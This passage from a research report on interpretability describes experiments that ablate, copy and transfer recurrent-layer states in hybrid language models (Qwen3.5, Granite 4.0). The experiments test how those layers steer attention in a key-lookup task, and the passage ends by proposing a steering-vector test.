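The study also shows that a null result can mislead. Removing the three layers' recurrent computation reduced layer 19's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers retrieved the answer instead. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, the same removal reduced accuracy to 13%.

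Patching too few layers can also hide their control over the answer. Copying the output of any one of the three layers never changed the answer, but copying all three outputs nearly always did. In Granite 4.0 7B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, two groups of recurrent layers guide two attention layers. Copying the output of the first group changed 3% of answers, and copying the outputs of both groups changed every answer.

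The computation can also transfer between architectures. Zeng and colleagues replaced both groups in Granite with the three-layer group from Qwen, using fitted linear maps to connect the two models' residual vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% when they removed Granite's groups without replacing them. Transfer in the other direction worked poorly, raising accuracy from 35% to 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model at the same depth.

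Copying states succeeded far more often here than editing along lens directions did in two-hop questions. The models and tasks differ, and so does the type of edit. A copied state comes from a real prompt and contains whatever the later layers use, in its usual form. A lens direction is one fixed pattern for a word, chosen for its average effect on the output. Copying shows that a site controls the answer, but not which part of the state does. One could narrow this down by building a state steering vector from "mango" and "banana" questions about many lists and adding it to the state for a new list. If attention then looked up the other key, the state would have a direction for the key that works across lists.
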